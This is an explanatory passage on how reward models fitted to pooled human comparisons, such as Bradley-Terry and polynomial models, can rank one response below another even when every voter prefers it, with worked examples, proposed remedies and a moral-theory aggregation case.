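Hollender and Kraiczy restate the counterexample with two voters, (1, 1) and (−1, 0), and three responses, a at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0). The first voter ranks them a, b, c, and the second ranks them c, b, a. Suppose the first voter has two thirds of the votes.

When the votes on a pair split two to one, the penalty is smallest if the favoured response leads by ln 2, or about 0.69, because the model then predicts the split exactly. All three pairs split this way, but the leads can't all be 0.69, because a's lead over c is the sum of a's lead over b and b's lead over c. The total penalty is smallest when a leads b and b leads c by about 0.47 each, so a leads c by about 0.94.

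These leads determine θ. Moving from b to a adds 1 to the first coordinate only, so the first entry of θ is 0.47. Moving from c to b adds 1 to both coordinates and should also add 0.47 to the reward, so the second entry is 0 and the learned reward does not depend on the second coordinate.

Now add a response c′ very close to c, at (−ε, 1.5ε), where ε is a tiny positive number. If θ stays the same, the scores are:

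| Response | First voter's score | Second voter's score | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| b | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | 0.5ε | ε | −0.47ε |

Both voters prefer c′ to c, but c′ gets the lower reward.

Adding a response also adds comparisons, which could change θ. Ge and colleagues deal with this by giving all three responses near-copies. Each comparison between two of the original responses then appears four times in almost the same form, so the best θ hardly moves. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that copying one response is enough. If only c has a copy, its comparisons count roughly twice, and the best θ moves to about (0.36, 0.17). The reward of c′ is then about −0.11ε, still below c's.

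The reversal occurs only when the copy is very close. With four responses, it occurs at ε = 0.001, but at ε = 0.02 the best reward ranks c′ above c. The further apart the two responses are, the more their comparison affects the fit.

The original proof contains a small error that can be corrected, as Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. The proof places c′ where the voter (1, 1) prefers c. Replacing that voter with one who gives more weight to the second coordinate fixes the error.

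### The direction of the learned reward

Measured anticlockwise from the horizontal axis, the first voter's preferred direction is 45° and the second's is 180°. A voter likes any move less than 90° from their own direction, so both voters like every move between 90° and 135°, including the move from c to c′, which is at about 124°. The learned reward (0.47, 0) points at 0° and increases only for moves less than 90° from that direction, so it decreases for every move that both voters like.

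A reward is safe if θ is a weighted sum of the voters' directions, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. As with any weighted sum of this kind, a response that every voter prefers then gets the higher reward. For these voters, weights α and β give

α(1, 1) + β(−1, 0) = (α − β, α)

The first entry can't be larger than the second, so the safe directions run from 45° to 180°. Both (0.47, 0) and (0.36, 0.17) fall outside this range. If θ is outside the safe range and there are moves that all voters like, the reward gets at least one of those moves wrong.

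A developer who knew the voters' directions could average them, weighted by their share of the votes, and get (0.33, 0.67), which is safe. But the developer can't tell from the comparisons that the first voter scores a, b and c at 3, 2 and 0, which makes the gap between b and c twice the gap between a and b. The fit makes the two gaps equal, which requires ignoring the second coordinate, the only reason the first voter likes c′.

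The failure can't occur with only a, b and c. These three points are not on a line, so a linear reward in two dimensions can produce any set of leads among them, as if each response's reward could be set separately. With the fourth response added, a linear reward can no longer produce every set of leads.

Hollender and Kraiczy also show that a limit on the length of θ can cause the failure with a single voter. Suppose the voter is (0.1, 1) and the responses are at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01). The voter's scores are 0.1, 0 and 0.009, so the third response should rank above the second. If θ must have length 1, the best fit is close to (1, 0), which ranks the third response last. Pointing θ towards the distant first response keeps the penalty low on the two comparisons that involve it, while the penalty on the comparison between the two close responses is about the same whichever way θ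 points. Disagreement between voters has a similar effect without an explicit limit, because a large lead for either response incurs a large penalty from the voters who prefer the other.

### More flexible reward models

Hollender and Kraiczy show that the failure persists even with more flexible, polynomial reward models, whatever maximum degree the developer sets. For degree d, their construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear reward, 8 for a quadratic and 112 for degree 10.

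The voter (1, 0) has two thirds of the votes, and the voter (0, 1) has the rest. They disagree about every pair except one. Most of the responses lie on parallel lines along which the reward −x − y rises by 1 when the first coordinate rises by 1 and the second falls by 2. This reward then ranks all the disputed pairs as the majority voter does. There are enough responses that no other polynomial of the permitted degree fits as well.

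The remaining pair has one response at (0, 0) and another at (δ, δ), for a tiny positive δ. Both voters prefer the second, since each likes an increase in one of the coordinates. But the fitted polynomial stays close to −x − y, so it gives the second response the lower reward. Near this pair, the reward increases fastest in a direction almost exactly opposite to the average of the voters' directions.

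Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of two or more units. For every fixed width, the principle can fail when the size of the parameters is limited by some finite bound. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, which current language models use.

All these proofs fix the size of the model first, then choose responses on which it fails. A larger model could rank the same responses correctly, but it would fail on others. The proofs also keep each response's list of numbers fixed. Halpern and colleagues note that in many reward models, training changes those numbers too.

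### Comparisons in every direction

Another remedy is to change the data. In the four-response example, three of the six comparisons involve a, which is far from both c and c′, while c and c′ are very close together. Hollender and Kraiczy consider an ideal dataset in which the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point evenly in all directions. If at least two voters have different directions, any linear reward that minimises the loss on this dataset satisfies the principle, even for pairs of responses outside it. The loss must be convex, nondecreasing, bounded below, and increasing at equal rewards, as the Bradley–Terry loss is.

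The proof uses the symmetry of the data, which makes each voter's part of the loss depend only on the angle between θ and the voter's direction when the length of θ is fixed. That part of the loss falls as the angle narrows. If θ gets an agreed move wrong, some rotation of θ narrows its angle to every voter's direction. In the example, turning (1, 0) anticlockwise by 30° reduces its angle to the first voter from 45° to 15° and its angle to the second from 180° to 150°. Both voters' losses fall, so the original θ can't have been the minimum.

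Even when the directions are evenly spread, a reward can contradict a preference that all voters share if comparisons are slightly longer in some directions than in others. Hollender and Kraiczy give an example with two voters who have nearly opposite directions and nearly equal votes, and they completed its proof with GPT-6.

A developer can correct the lengths by dividing each difference between two responses by its length before computing the loss, which leaves every voter's preferences unchanged. Evening out the directions is harder because it may require giving rare comparisons more weight or collecting new ones. Hollender and Kraiczy do not establish how much data a real model would need.

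Even the ideal dataset doesn't guarantee that the reward follows the majority on every pair when a linear reward could do so. It isn't clear that the reward should, because with two voters, a rule that always followed the majority would have to adopt the first voter's direction when that voter has 51% of the votes and switch to the second's when the first has 49%. A compromise might be better in both cases.

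### Building the principle into the fit

Ge and colleagues keep ordinary data and replace the loss. They first show that any rule for linear rewards violates the principle for some set of voters if it uses only the majority's preferred response in each pair. Such a rule can't distinguish a narrow majority from a unanimous one.

Their own rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, counts how many rivals each response beats by majority vote. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the eligible response with the highest count. A response is eligible only if some linear reward would produce the ranking up to and including it without reversing a unanimous preference. The rule satisfies Pareto optimality by construction, but it relies on the assumption that a linear reward could produce each voter's ranking.

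Real rankings may not meet that condition. Nasipuri and colleagues give the example of three responses at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. A linear reward can rank them only in that order or its reverse, so if everyone puts the middle response first, no linear reward can agree. They therefore add a separate correction s to each response, called slack:

r(x) = θ · x + sₓ

If θ is 1 and the middle response gets a slack of 1.001, the rewards are 0, 2.001 and 2, and the middle response ranks first.

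Unlimited slack could produce any ranking without using θ at all, so the method keeps the total as small as possible. It solves a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum of the variables subject to linear constraints:

- For each unanimous pair and each majority pair it keeps, the preferred response must lead by at least a set margin, with slack included.
- Each entry of θ must be between −1 and 1.
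- The quantity to minimise is the total size of the slacks plus a penalty for each pair in which θ alone falls short of the margin.

Majority preferences can form a cycle, with a beating b, b beating c and c beating a. The method drops enough majority pairs to break every cycle but never drops a unanimous pair. The program therefore always has a solution, and the reward, with the slacks included, respects every unanimous preference in the data.

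But a new response has no slack, so a developer who deploys the reward model has to use θ alone, without the guarantee. Nasipuri and colleagues tested how often θ alone gets pairs wrong in simulations with 11 voters, 50 responses and 25 features (the numbers that describe each response). Their method made fewer errors than a linear Bradley–Terry model, and the gap widened as the voters' rankings became more varied.

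They also used the Habermas Machine's deliberation data, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial combined 500 questions, for a total of 2,000 statements with 768 features each. These are the percentages of pairs that each method ranked the wrong way round:

| Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.51 | 2.24 | 22.71 |
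| Least slack only | 1.59 | 0.65 | 1.91 |
| Least slack plus penalty | 1.39 | 0.44 | 1.72 |

Nasipuri and colleagues report a 16.12% reduction in total violations. This figure is the drop in percentage points, from 17.51% to 1.39%, so the relative reduction is about 92%. Most of the drop comes from pairs on which people disagreed. The percentages imply that about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous, so the improvement on those pairs accounts for only about half a point of the 16.12.

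When Nasipuri and colleagues compressed the statements into fewer features, Bradley–Terry made fewer errors on unanimous pairs than their method with the penalty:

| Features | All pairs, slack plus penalty | All pairs, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous pairs, slack plus penalty | Unanimous pairs, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 23.48 | 25.71 | 9.26 | 8.34 |
| 250 | 20.60 | 23.91 | 8.04 | 6.29 |
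| 500 | 13.31 | 20.50 | 5.07 | 3.34 |

A likely reason is that the linear program treats every pair alike, whether the vote was 5–0 or 3–2. The Bradley–Terry loss counts every vote, so a unanimous pair has more influence on the fit. A developer who cares most about unanimous preferences could give those pairs a larger penalty in the program.

Nasipuri and colleagues measured errors on the same pairs they used to fit the models, so their results don't show how well either method ranks new statements. They also capped the Bradley–Terry fit at 100 steps, and some of its errors may come from stopping too early.

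### How much the reversals matter

Bradley–Terry's errors on unanimous pairs in the deliberation data may not be examples of the theorem. The theorem assumes that voters' rankings are linear, so that some linear reward could respect all their unanimous preferences. Real people's rankings needn't be linear in a statement's features, and if they aren't, there may be no θ that respects every unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and don't claim to outperform existing methods.

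Unanimity is also rare when there are many annotators. If each annotator independently has an 80% chance of preferring a particular response, all three of three annotators will prefer it about half the time, but all twenty of twenty will do so only about 1% of the time. This is why Hollender and Kraiczy think the unanimity requirement matters more for a short list of principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Halpern and colleagues defend studying the requirement even if perfect agreement is unusual, because a method that violates it ignores the strongest consensus voters can express.

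In practice, a single annotator often judges each comparison. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that the usual method in that case follows the majority on each pair. But Nasipuri and colleagues note that the result assumes an unrestricted reward model, and the failures in this section come from restricting it.

A reward model can rank a pair wrongly and still put first a response that no alternative beats for every voter. In the four-response example, the reversed pair is at the bottom of the ranking. The top response is a, the first voter's favourite, so no alternative is better for both voters. The polynomial construction also puts the majority voter's favourite first.

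However, a small change to the example does affect the top of the ranking. Suppose the near-copy is of a instead of c, at (2 − ε, 1 + 1.5ε). Both voters prefer this copy to a, but the best θ is now about (0.52, −0.17), which ranks a first, so the response with the highest reward fails even the weak test. The voters may lose very little because the copy is so close to a, but a small difference between the numbers that represent two responses can still matter to a reader.

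The size of the error in the reward also matters. Halpern and colleagues describe the standard form of training, in which the ideal result multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β controls how strongly training pursues reward. With β = 20, if the worse response's reward is 0.1 higher than the better one's, training multiplies the ratio of the worse response's probability to the better one's by about 7.4. If its reward is 0.0001 higher, which is about the gap in the four-response example at ε = 0.001, the ratio rises by only 0.2%.

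### Moral theories with changing weights

A weighted sum with positive weights satisfies the weak Pareto principle, but only if every option is scored with the same weights. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) studies what happens when the weights vary. The voters are moral theories, and each has a credence, which measures confidence in the theory or the share of people who support it. An option's overall score is the average of the theories' scores, weighted by their credences.

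Szabo and Modgil argue that credences should depend on the situation. A theory that judges actions by their consequences deserves less weight if the agent can't predict those consequences well. Some actions have less predictable consequences than others, so Szabo and Modgil let the credences differ from one action to another.

In their example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital has time to save only one of two rooms. The left room holds scarce insulin that many patients may need, and the right room holds an unconscious patient. Under act utilitarianism, the robot calculates the consequences of each action. Under two-level utilitarianism, it follows rules where they exist, and here a rule about saving lives covers the right room but not the left.

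The initial credences are 0.6 for act utilitarianism and 0.4 for two-level utilitarianism. The robot has little computing power, so Szabo and Modgil multiply a credence by 0.1 wherever the theory relies on predicted consequences. They then rescale each room's credences to add up to 1.

| | Left room: credence | Left room: score | Right room: credence | Right room: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
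| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted average | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories prefer the left room, but the right room has the higher average. With the original credences for both rooms, the left would average 2.2 and the right 1.2.

Szabo and Modgil prove that such reversals are possible for a broad class of methods for combining theories and adjusting credences. A reversal can happen only if one theory scores the worse option higher than another theory scores the better one. Here, the right room scores 3 under two-level utilitarianism, while the left room scores only 1 under act utilitarianism.

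Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within separate groups reverses when the groups are combined. Their example is the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted men at a higher rate overall, although several of its largest departments admitted women at a higher rate. A larger share of the women had applied to departments that were hard to get into. They conclude that the reversal in their own example is not a defect, and that methods that combine theories without regard to context are too limited.

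The analogy is weaker than it looks, because an admission rate has a fixed zero and a moral theory's score may not. If both rooms' scores under act utilitarianism were 10 points higher, the left room would still lead by 1 point under that theory. But the averages would become 8.2 for the left and about 3.9 for the right, and the reversal would disappear. If the credences were the same for both rooms, adding 10 points to both scores could not change which room had the higher average.

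The adjustment also doesn't penalise the left room for its unreliable predictions. Both theories rely on predictions there, so both credences shrink by the same factor, and rescaling restores them to 0.6 and 0.4. The right room scores higher because, for that room, the adjustment shifts credence towards the theory that gives it 3 instead of 0. If the robot can't predict what saving the insulin would achieve, it would be more direct to revise the theories' scores for the left room. The theories might then no longer agree that the left room is better, and the weak Pareto principle would not apply if they disagreed.
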